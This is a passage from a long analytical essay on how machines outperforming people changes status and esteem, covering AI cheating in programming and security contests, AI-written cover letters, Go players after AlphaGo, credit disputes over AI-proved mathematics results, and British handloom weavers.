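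The logs are hard to interpret. Codeforces removed 2–3% of entrants in the two lowest divisions, about 1.8% in the second division and 0.18% in the top one. These rates did not rise sharply after the ban, and in two divisions they fell slightly, but two possible signs of automation became more common. The share of accepted programs written in Python rose, and more contestants solved problems at almost perfectly regular intervals.

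Pan and colleagues warn that neither trace proves that any individual cheated. The timing evidence is weaker still, because the study included people who had solved as few as three problems. Three solutions have only two gaps between them, and if people solved problems at random moments, about one in twenty such contestants would have gaps regular enough to meet the study's strictest cut-off. Luck alone would not increase the number of these cases over time, but a growing number of entrants would.

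Figures on wrongful bans are also hard to interpret. Staff at another platform used the number of bans they later reversed to estimate that an innocent contestant's risk of being banned is well below 0.01%. But they also said that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed, so a low number of reversals could mean either that the bans are accurate or that wrongful bans are rarely overturned.

Interviewees gave more direct evidence of cheating. One official said his team could catch two hundred AI cheats in an evening and see them return the next week with new accounts. Volunteers leaked deliberately fragile solutions into chat groups where people trade answers, and hundreds of submissions then failed at once on the same obscure test. In *Goodbye 2025*, the user ink65536 (2026) reported moving from 3,141st place to 3,017th in the contest of that name when Codeforces removed entrants. That implies 124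 removals above him, or about 4% of those ranked higher, though he only assumed that all of them had used AI.

Pan and colleagues propose rules modelled on chess:

- Organisers would compare online ratings with results from supervised contests, and review anyone who jumps by 500 points or more online but keeps doing badly in person.
- Experienced problem setters and coaches would examine doubtful cases, much as arbiters do.
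- Users could report suspects, but a report alone would not be enough for a ban.
- Platforms would publish a scale of penalties and anonymised summaries of the evidence.

One contestant suggested an "audit lottery", in which a random sample of contestants would have to explain their code aloud after each round. That would test understanding directly, though someone could still study a machine's answer before the interview. Another proposal was to run separate contests with and without AI. Platform staff objected that richer contestants would buy better models for the AI contest, and that the contest without AI would have the same enforcement problems as before.

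The interviews took place between May and August 2025, just before an OpenAI system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals, so the temptation has grown since. The World Finals are much better protected because organisers search contestants on entry and cut their computers off from the internet.

### Security contests and Advent of Code

In a capture-the-flag contest, people break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden strings called flags. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a large online contest for students and other learners. In 2026 it drew 14,286 participants, and its scoring stopped working for the top participants. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares six years of records.

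| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6–50 | 71% | 81% | 100% |

The top fifty teams all completed every task, so only their finishing times separated them. The median time to the first solve of a hard task fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes. A team's place may now depend on how well it has automated its work, which is a different skill from the one organisers set out to rank.

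The university cannot see what software people use at home. Kearns and colleagues considered whether easier tasks, leaked answers or a stronger field could explain the results, and judged AI the most likely explanation. Leaks are unlikely because the fast solutions came as soon as the contest opened, on new problems. Their argument against easier tasks relies on the organisers' own view that difficulty had not changed. They also report that among people who returned for a second year, the share who improved their percentile fell from 84% before AI tools were common to 41% afterwards. This drop may be weak evidence about learning, since a person's percentile can fall even as they improve, if others improve faster.

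Some participants relied on AI agents, which found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them unchecked. These participants then wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification and ask them to get the websites taken down.

Advent of Code, a popular series of programming puzzles released each December, used to award points on a global leaderboard to the first hundred people to solve each puzzle. Its creator, Eric Wastl, removed the leaderboard after ten years. He explains that it put great stress on him, the servers and many users. Some people took it so seriously that they launched denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic, and many wrongly concluded from their times that they were bad programmers.

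Wastl does not mention AI among these reasons. He complains that people went "way outside the spirit of the contest", which could include using AI. He also advises against using AI on the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym for you. AI may have contributed, but his account is mostly about what happens when people care too much about rank. He kept the private leaderboards, where groups of friends or colleagues set their own rules about AI.

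### Cover letters

Employers also judge applicants by work they do unobserved at home. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, one of the researchers below told the Tuck School of Business that an employer on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs, may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. A carefully tailored letter used to help a worker stand out.

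Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site from 2021 to mid-2024. They used a language model to score how closely each cover letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT came out, employers valued a letter that scored one standard deviation higher as much as a bid that was $26 lower. By 2024 that value had fallen to about $15. Better-tailored letters also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well.

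Galdin and Silbert build on Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a signal works if it takes able people less effort than others. Writing a good cover letter took time, and in their model only the abler workers found it worthwhile. With a language model, anyone can write one with almost no effort, so employers can no longer use the letters to identify abler workers.

To estimate the effect on hiring, they simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers bore most of the harm, while employers lost almost nothing because lower pay made up for weaker hires.

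These percentages describe a complete loss of the signal, but employers still put some value on tailored letters in 2024. Other research supports the direction of the change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a separate study of the same site, found that the link between tailored letters and employers' replies weakened by 51%. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from weaker ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not win them more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants had used AI put more value on good letters that people had written themselves, though they can reward those letters only if they can recognise them.

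As employers relied less on cover letters, they gave more weight to workers' records on the site. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT, and as much as a $46 lower bid afterwards. This helped workers who already had good reviews, but not newcomers, who had none and made up more than four-fifths of applicants in the later period.

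### Who gains from supervision, and who is shut out

If people trust only what they can watch someone do, status should depend more on supervised contests, interviews and exams. Skilled, honest people who can attend will gain, because a good result achieved in person is again hard to fake. They will also escape some of the suspicion that now falls on anyone who does surprisingly well online.

Some programmers cannot enter supervised contests. The ICPC is for university students and the main international programming olympiad is for secondary-school pupils, so a self-taught programmer of thirty can enter neither. In-person events also require travel, time off and sometimes a visa. Online ratings were open to people who could not enter these contests, and Pan and colleagues heard that in some countries a high rating could get an undergraduate a well-paid job. Their proposal to compare online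 and supervised results would be hardest on people with no supervised results, who could not clear themselves of suspicion. Monitoring people at home would help some of them, but a platform official warned that it would be costly and would disadvantage those with slow connections or old computers.

Early chess computers helped isolated players most. A student far from any club can now learn from an excellent machine, but may find it harder than before to convince anyone that they have learned.

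Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparison to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where people know each other and can agree on rules about AI. That would let more people come first at something. But a classroom ranking means little to an employer in another city, who will probably look for a result from a well-known supervised contest or exam. Places in these are limited, so competition for them could become more zero-sum even if the contests and exams are fair. The universities, federations and testing companies that run them would gain power over people's careers, and some of the deference to them would come from dominance.

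## What being surpassed does to the players: Go since 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go players had much less time than chess players to get used to stronger machines. Until 2016, programs were far weaker than professionals, but by the middle of 2017 nobody could beat the best one in an even game. Professionals had to decide whether to see the programs as rivals, teachers, or something outside the competition.

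### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol expected to win all five games against AlphaGo in March 2016 but lost four. At first he told reporters that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more (Scientific American, *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*). He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became number one through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He attributed his one win to a bug in Google's code.

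If people compare themselves only with other people, this is a strange reason to stop. AlphaGo's win over Lee did not make any other human better than he was, although the website Go Ratings added the program to its list of the world's top players in 2016. Lee was already behind Ke Jie of China and others at the start of that year, when the site ranked him fourth, according to a commenter on the forum essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*. Age may also have played a part, since he was 36 when he retired and had been a professional for almost 25 years.

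Lee's later interviews suggest that he missed his role in the game more than his rank. In August 2026 he told a Korean newspaper that he had taken it for granted that he would help advance the game's technique or show where it should go (연, 2026, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*). Before AlphaGo, the best professionals' moves were the best evidence of how Go should be played, and everyone else studied them. Their skill was valued partly for the knowledge of the game it produced, which AlphaGo's successors now supply better and for free. Lee's retirement is therefore less of an exception to what happened in chess, because a ban on engines at the board could not protect the role he lost.

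Lee also told the New York Times in 2024 that people used to be in awe of originality and innovation, and that much of that awe has vanished since AI appeared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. The same article says he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. In February 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that "Go has become a mind sport," as quoted in the forum thread begun by Matovic (2026), *Article*. He had learned the game as an art, and he thinks copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

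AlphaGo did not feel like a proper rival to him either. Lee said that playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, with none of the rhythm he expected from an opponent (Asia Business Daily, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*). But in September 2026 he said Go had shown how quickly human ability rises when people study AI, and described the gap between himself and today's best player as "heaven and earth" (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He still regrets what the game has turned into.

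### Shin Jinseo and the match with KataGo

He was comparing himself with Shin Jinseo, who is also from South Korea and is ranked first in the world. In December 2018 a Korean program called Handol beat five of the country's top professionals in turn, finishing with Shin, who was already ranked first in Korea (Asia Business Daily, *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'*). Shin kept playing, and by 2023 he had won more than a billion won (very roughly $700,000) a year in prize money for four years running, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. He was a teenager in 2016, so he had spent much less of his career than Lee in a world where the best human player was also the best authority on the game.

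In July 2026 Shin played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a free engine that many professionals train with. He lost the first and won the next two. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented the result as an encouraging sign of human capabilities, but the organisers had given Shin a good deal of help:

- Shin, playing Black, put two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz, in *Go Lives*, values that head start at about 18.5 points.
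- Shin had five hours a game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains.
- The organisers had also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play aggressively when it gives a handicap, according to Morse.

Even so, Shin's result was remarkable. FineArt, another top engine, gives professionals the same two stones in casual online games and wins about 90% of them. When it loses, the margin is usually a point or two. Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, so he gave back only about 7 points of his 18.5-point head start. Morse calculates that the game would have been close if Black had only moved first and White hadn't received the usual 7.5 or so points for moving second, though he says he doesn't really believe this.

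Shin's way of winning depended on having first learned from KataGo. In the second game he chose an enormous memorised opening sequence that filled a corner, which left fewer chances for him to lose his lead. KataGo evaluated the position as hard for its opponent, but Shin had already learned the answers from it. The middle of the game was harder. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, and that he calmed himself down until he found the right move.

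Morse doubts that "rival" is quite the right word even here. He says a player with a handicap against an engine is mostly trying to make sure that nothing goes horribly wrong, not to beat the opponent in the usual sense. Shin still earned five-sixths as much cash for beating KataGo with a handicap as Wang Xinghao of China had earned a month earlier for winning the LG Cup, one of the main international tournaments for human players. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin received 250 million won, including his match fee, and a Genesis car. Wang received 300 million won and had knocked Shin out in the semifinal, according to Star News Korea (2026).

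The sponsors hope to hold the match every year, inviting the top human player each time and gradually making KataGo stronger. If they do, playing KataGo will become one of the rewards for ranking first among humans. The machine would then make the human ranking more valuable, which is close to the opposite of what Lee felt.

### How much professionals improved

Most professionals now prepare in a similar way to Shin. Leela, the first strong Go engine that anyone could download, became available in February 2017. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how professional play changed afterwards, using 750,990 moves from 25,033 major games played by 1,242 professionals between 2015 and 2019. For each move, they calculated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the engine's best choice.

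Before Leela's release, the average move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average reduction was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30%. Players also made between 0.15 and 0.50 fewer errors per game, where an error is a move that reduces the chance of winning by at least ten points. The reduction from the worst mistake in a game shrank by four to seven points.

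Young players improved most. Choi and colleagues expected this because younger people tend to be more open to new tools and less invested in old habits. Every game of Go has one winner, so if all the professionals had improved equally, nobody would have gained a place. But young players improved more, so older players presumably lost places to them even as their own moves got better.

Something else could have raised the standard of play after 2017. Gaessler and Piezunka could compare Soviet chess players, who had no computers, with Western ones, but Go offers no such comparison because a free download reached every Go-playing country at about the same time. A 2023 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences by Minkyu Shin (not the player) and colleagues covers a much longer period. According to Scientific American, they scored 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 by having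 KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations of each. The quality of human decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and started to climb after 2016–17. That pattern does not fit a gradual improvement that was already under way.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues also measured originality by how early each game departed from all previously recorded play. Novelty rose sharply after 2016–17, with most games' first new move now coming by move 35. On average, new moves had been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo but were better afterwards. The researchers concluded that memorising engine moves could not fully explain the rise in quality and was unlikely to explain the rise in novelty.

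Both studies judge humans by how closely they agree with an engine, so a player who copies an engine's move without understanding it gets full credit. They may also leave most of the game unmeasured. Choi and colleagues' totals work out to exactly thirty moves per game, and the novelty measure stops at move 60, while each of Shin Jinseo's games against KataGo ran past 200. One participant in the discussion of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* says that play has improved only before move 60, where people can reproduce memorised moves. Another suggests a milder explanation, that the opening may be where engines have found the most that humans can use. Shin held off KataGo through the long middle of the second game, so at least one human can still play very well after his memorised moves run out. But he was already exceptional, and he was protecting a lead.

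### Copying the engine

Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) reports that players now train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, often without knowing why the moves are good, and that competing professionally without an engine is essentially impossible. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jinseo's moves match the engine's choice more than 37% of the time, and that many players and fans find modern openings repetitive. As in chess, much of the extra study is probably a positional arms race.

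Complaints about sameness and the finding that novelty has risen can both be right. Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared each game with past games, whereas bored spectators compare it with other recent ones. When professionals all abandon the openings of the 1990s for the same few engine favourites, their games differ from the old ones but resemble one another. Those favourites are also short patterns that each occupy one corner, and patterns in the four corners can be combined in a huge number of ways, so a board full of familiar patterns may still be new as a whole. Morse thinks the engines' main lesson was flexibility. They showed that a player can break off almost any standard sequence partway through if something elsewhere on the board matters more.

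Players may not fully understand the engine moves they copy. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says in the MIT Technology Review feature that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind these moves. One leading player in the feature describes learning from AI as building up a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Lee Changho, who dominated the game before Lee Sedol, says in UNIST's *Beyond the Answer* that seeing the correct move is different from understanding the process behind it.

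A commenter on the forum essay suggests that players might put up with this because copying wins games and raises their ranking, which peers respect, even if they learn less than they think. For most people, the commenter reckons, status matters more than skill at Go. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why players go on memorising moves that they admit they don't understand. The incentive differs from that in correspondence chess, where everyone may consult an engine throughout the game and almost everyone draws. A Go professional must memorise the engine's moves and then play the rest of the game unaided, so the results still distinguish between players.

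Better openings for everyone should make the field more even, and the MIT Technology Review feature says they have narrowed the gap between players. Uri Blass, a regular in Matovic's thread, objects that top players probably have better memories and can learn more openings in the same time. Shin's position at the top fits Blass's objection better than it fits a narrowing gap. Morse considers Shin far more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess. Most professionals may have moved closer together while Shin has pulled ahead of them all.

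### Women and others outside the old training circles

Serious Go students used to depend heavily on other people to improve. In some countries the most promising lived in a master's house, and elite training groups were mostly male. Digital Watch reports that women have used AI to make up for being shut out of those groups, and that several have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time.

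The claim is plausible, since early chess computers also helped the players who had the fewest strong opponents nearby. But a handful of finalists is weak evidence, because individual women had beaten the best men well before engines. Most famously, Rui Naiwei took one of Korea's oldest titles from Cho Hunhyun in 2000. A better test would track the average rating gap between men and women over many years to see whether it started to close around 2017. Blass says that the gap has not shrunk in chess, where engines have been around for longer. Another forum member replies that top-level training in Go had been less open to women. If so, engines help people most where access to human teaching had been restricted.

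Some of the best evidence on deference also comes from the women interviewed for the MIT Technology Review feature. When they used engines to analyse leading men's games, the men stopped looking infallible. "Now, I know that they make mistakes," one said. Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige predicts something like this. It also suggests why top Go players may have lost more of this respect than top chess players did. Young Go professionals needed to learn from the masters and now need them less, whereas chess fans admired Carlsen without ever needing lessons from him.

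Players still get things from one another that an engine does not provide. One participant in the discussion of the forum essay says Go engines are too strong to be good partners for playing or reviewing a game, and that at school they could not replace the social exchange between players. A strong human can tell a weaker one which mistake to fix first, so teachers may keep some of their standing even after they stop being the best source of moves.

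### Players, prize money and spectators

Go was losing players long before AlphaGo. In Japan, the Japan Productivity Center's annual leisure survey counted roughly eleven million players in the early 1980s and only two to three million by 2015. The number has kept falling since. AI cannot have caused the earlier decline, which was much larger, and the later decline looks like a continuation of it. An AI effect would be easier to believe if the fall in Japan had sped up after 2016 while similar pastimes held steady. Shogi, the Japanese chess game, is not a clean comparison because it has had superhuman engines for about as long as Go has.

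AlphaGo also brought Go more attention than it had ever had in the West. The number of players can fall even as attention rises, because most people who read about a famous match never take up the game.

Sponsors still fund the top of the professional game. In 2021, five years after AlphaGo, Choi and colleagues counted more than ten major professional tournaments a year in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, mostly sponsored by large companies, and put the first prize in Japan's Kisei tournament at $413,000. The LG Cup's 300 million won and Shin's annual winnings are further evidence of this. But these figures concern a few stars and don't show whether an ordinary professional, who lives on match fees and teaching, earns more or less than in 2015. Engines compete with professionals most directly in teaching, so any loss of income should appear there first.

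According to Digital Watch, fans still prefer to watch humans and like their personalities, mistakes and comebacks. But they also watch humans play AI, which still gives them a human to cheer for. Morse says that casual online games between professionals and FineArt are quite popular, and the match in Seoul was a larger event of the same kind.

### Competing with a robot, and losing a job to one

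Lee and Shin are unusual people, and each had many reasons for what he did. Experiments can better isolate the effect of the machine, although their subjects are ordinary people doing dull tasks.

*Monetary-Incentive Competition Between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 people competed one at a time against a robot arm. In each of ten rounds, the person and the robot counted how often a letter appeared in a string of characters and put a block in the matching bin. The higher the person's score relative to the robot's, the better their chance of winning a cash prize. The researchers varied the size of the prize and the robot's performance.

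People sorting blocks in a laboratory tried slightly less hard when the robot next to them did better. They also liked it less, thought it more competent, and rated their own competence lower. The drop in effort need not have had anything to do with pride, because trying hard makes less sense when a prize becomes harder to win. Economists have found the same discouragement in contests between humans. The lower self-ratings are more telling, because participants judged themselves against the robot even though their standing among other people didn't depend on the task.

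Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) reached an apparently opposite result in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*. In a series of scenarios and surveys, they asked more than 2,000 people how they felt about workers losing jobs to robots or software, and to other people. Most people preferred a human replacement when the job was someone else's, but tended to prefer a robot when it was their own. Losing out to a robot threatened their self-worth less, because it did not suggest that a comparable person was better than they were. But they saw it as a greater threat to their economic future, presumably because a worker can retrain to compete with a colleague but not with software that keeps improving.

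This supports the idea that people mainly measure themselves against other people. Most of the participants were only imagining a loss, though, and an imagined loss to a robot is easier to accept than a real one. The studies also made different comparisons. Granulo and colleagues asked people to compare losing to a machine with losing to a person, whereas Kshirsagar and colleagues compared losing to a good robot with competing against a worse one. Someone can find it painful to be outdone by a machine and more painful to be outdone by a colleague.

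How the contest is set up probably matters too. In the laboratory, the robot worked beside the participant, did the same task and competed for the same prize, so it was about as much a part of the participant's reference group as a machine can be. Ke Jie was in a similar position when he played AlphaGo online around New Year 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that another professional who ran into him afterwards found him "a bit shocked" and repeating that it was too strong. Most Go players today use an engine in private after a game, when there is nothing to win from it, so they can learn from it without being outranked by it.

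This would also fit the difference between Lee and Shin. Lee played the machine in public, expecting to win, and it took over the part of his work that he cared about most. Shin grew up studying with engines and played KataGo on terms that assumed he was weaker, so he lost little standing when he lost the first game and gained a lot when he won the next two. Two careers cannot prove the idea. If it is right, an employer who posts workers' output on the same scoreboard as a machine's should expect some of them to feel less competent and try less hard, even if their rank among their colleagues has not changed.

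## Skills valued for what they produce: mathematics and paid work

Chess and Go champions kept their audiences because spectators want to see what a human can do. The main objection to generalising from these games is that most people earn esteem at work by producing something others need, such as a correct diagnosis or software that runs. Unlike chess organisers, patients and companies have no reason to ban a machine that does the work better, and once they use one, they have less reason to look up to the people who used to do it.

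Mathematics in 2026 is a good test because machines overtook people in it within months and mathematicians have written about the experience at length. Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that AI systems now prove and check results better than the best humans. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. The test is imperfect because pure mathematicians' living depends less on useful results than a translator's does. They often work on questions that nobody outside the field needs answered, and universities pay them partly to teach.

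### What the Fields medallists say mathematics is for

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark because they see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

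Their argument is partly that solving a famous problem used to be a sign that human understanding had advanced. The problem had resisted every known method, so whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. A machine can supply the answer without anyone doing this work, so a solved problem no longer guarantees that any human understands more than before.

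The medallists' view that solving problems was never the point of mathematics is older than the threat from machines. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. So although the view suits mathematicians now that machines are getting better at solving problems, it didn't start as a retreat like the one many people made over chess, when they narrowed what they meant by thinking.

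The profession has not always rewarded understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees with them about understanding, but points out that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

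The Fields Medal often goes to people who settle famous problems. Hong Wang won one in July 2026, largely for proving the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture with Joshua Zahl, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The conjecture concerns how much space a needle needs to turn in every direction. On 6 October OpenAI released proofs of two related conjectures, one in four dimensions.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other critic published with Doğan, accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. He compares this with finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and now takes no expertise. People do not mourn that convenience, he says. His employer sells AI, but the comparison is fair for skills valued for their product. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and they had no reason to keep admiring the calculation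 once they could use a satellite receiver instead.

In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says he shares his colleagues' fear for their jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the aims of mathematical research.

### Who gets credit for Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite even when the outside force acting on it is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they used about a century of machine time in total.

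Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that speeds can become infinite with no outside force.

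Mathematicians usually settle such disputes by looking at dated drafts and asking who attended which talk. This dispute depends largely on what a company's staff had heard and what text its model had processed, and outsiders cannot easily check either. Some mathematicians had already accused OpenAI of research misconduct in August, when it released ten AI-generated results over a weekend, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

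People rarely fight over worthless credit, so being first to solve a great problem evidently still brings esteem, even when machines do much of the work. But the parties may want the credit for different reasons. OpenAI can use a famous proof to advertise its models, while an academic's career depends on a reputation for original ideas.

It has also become harder to tell how much credit a person named on a result deserves. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but other mathematicians can't tell from it how much of the thinking was Alpöge's, which they would need to know to judge his ability.

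### Whether a machine can be an author

Three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute, a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. The researchers ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to find and cite the people whose ideas a machine has drawn on. They write that credit and responsibility should stay with humans. They also worry that hiring and funding committees will start to reward AI use for its own sake, which would disadvantage people who can't get the best systems or don't want to use them.

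Thousands of people have signed the Leiden Declaration, though not all agree with every point. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney wrote beside his signature that allowing only human authors was already unrealistic.

AI companies have set their own authorship practices. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had earned the credit. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), which reports this, adds that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Anthropic nevertheless names Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship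 mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

Who is named as a paper's author affects who can gain status from a theorem. If the paper names a company, readers have no particular person to admire. If it names Claude, a machine appears on the same list as people, much as AlphaGo once appeared among human players on Go Ratings. If only humans may be named, someone who did little more than type a question can get credit for a machine's idea.

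By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, according to the same Quanta report. The real share is probably higher, because authors can leave it out. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking a week of new submissions in two fields for statements about AI. He also wanted to write politely to some authors about their duty to report their methods.

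### From proving to explaining

The same mathematician has often chosen a problem, found the proof and explained it to others. With AI, different people can do these jobs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists three groups who contribute to human understanding of an AI-assisted proof: those who build the tools, those who use them to solve the problem, and those who understand the solution and help others understand it.

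Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who signed neither declaration, would give more credit to people who explain and integrate machine results than to people who generate them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises his proposal. He imagines future mathematicians choosing results from the vast number that AI generates and writing books about them. In 2000 he predicted a stage at which only a few outstanding mathematicians could find proofs that computers could not.

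Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to care less about who owns a result and more about judgement, understanding and communication. They want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, which, like supervised contests, show what a person can do without help.

Two other proposals would reward nearly opposite things. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give credit only for the parts of a paper that standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept, even if the author did the rest by hand. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) instead urges departments to value AI-free papers more highly in promotion decisions. Guo's proposal treats a proof as a product, while the second treats it as a performance, like a chess game.

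Both proposals have practical problems. Under Guo's rule, a mathematician gets less credit for the same work every time the tools improve. A bonus for AI-free papers would reward mathematicians who lied about using AI, because nobody can check how they work in private.

Giving explainers the most credit would also reverse an old ranking. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". The public has valued explainers more than Hardy did. Grant Sanderson built a large YouTube following with his mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown well before AI could do research, much as Levy Rozman did in chess.

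Some evidence, mostly from one event, suggests a change in what mathematicians want people to do. In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic agreed to give $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged to match it. About 2,000 people signed a letter against the event, and another 2,000 applied to take part or judge.

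The organisers dropped the open problems after the two sides had talked, OpenAI had withdrawn and the students had parted ways with Anthropic. Teams would instead look for better proofs of results people had already proved, including one whose original proof runs to more than 250 pages. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors. The new format rewards understanding, as the medallists would like. But 2,000 people had applied to an event advertised as a chance to solve open problems, so many people still wanted to solve them.

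Jobs and prizes would provide better evidence. If esteem is shifting toward exposition, universities should start hiring people for their expository writing, and major prizes should go to people who made a machine's proof intelligible. Many people have proposed these changes, but there is little sign so far that anyone has made them. Hiring is slow, so a few months without change is only weak evidence against such a shift.

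It is also unclear how long explaining will remain a human strength. Doğan asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems and not at the rest of mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do, though they think interpreting mathematical culture will always need humans. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should keep exercising these capacities even where machines are as good or better. That is a reason to keep doing mathematics, but it also means valuing explanation as a performance. A student who only wants to understand a proof will go to whichever person or AI explains it best.

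### British handloom weavers

Mathematicians have lived with this for only months, so a better guide to the long run is the experience of the weavers who made cotton cloth by hand in nineteenth-century Britain. Their work was clearly valued for its product. The figures below are rough. The numbers of weavers and their earnings are based on George Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910), and the numbers of power looms are based on Edward Baines's history of the industry (1835).

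| | Power looms | Cotton handloom weavers | Typical weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1805 | very few | 184,000 | 23 shillings |
| About 1820 | 14,000 | 240,000 | 8 shillings |
| About 1830 | 55,000 | 240,000 | 6 shillings |

By 1850 there were about 250,000 power looms and only 43,000 handloom weavers. Food prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so the weavers' earnings fell less in real terms than in the table, but the loss was still severe.

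The weavers had once been proud of their position. Gilbert French's 1859 biography of the inventor Samuel Crompton describes Bolton weavers who walked about with five-pound notes in their hatbands and objected to other craftsmen using their rooms in the pub. French was writing half a century later about some of the best-paid weavers, and the historian Duncan Bythell warned against taking such memories as typical of the trade. By the 1830s Parliament was holding inquiries into weavers' poverty. Nobody surveyed what their neighbours thought of them, but few people can have envied them by then.

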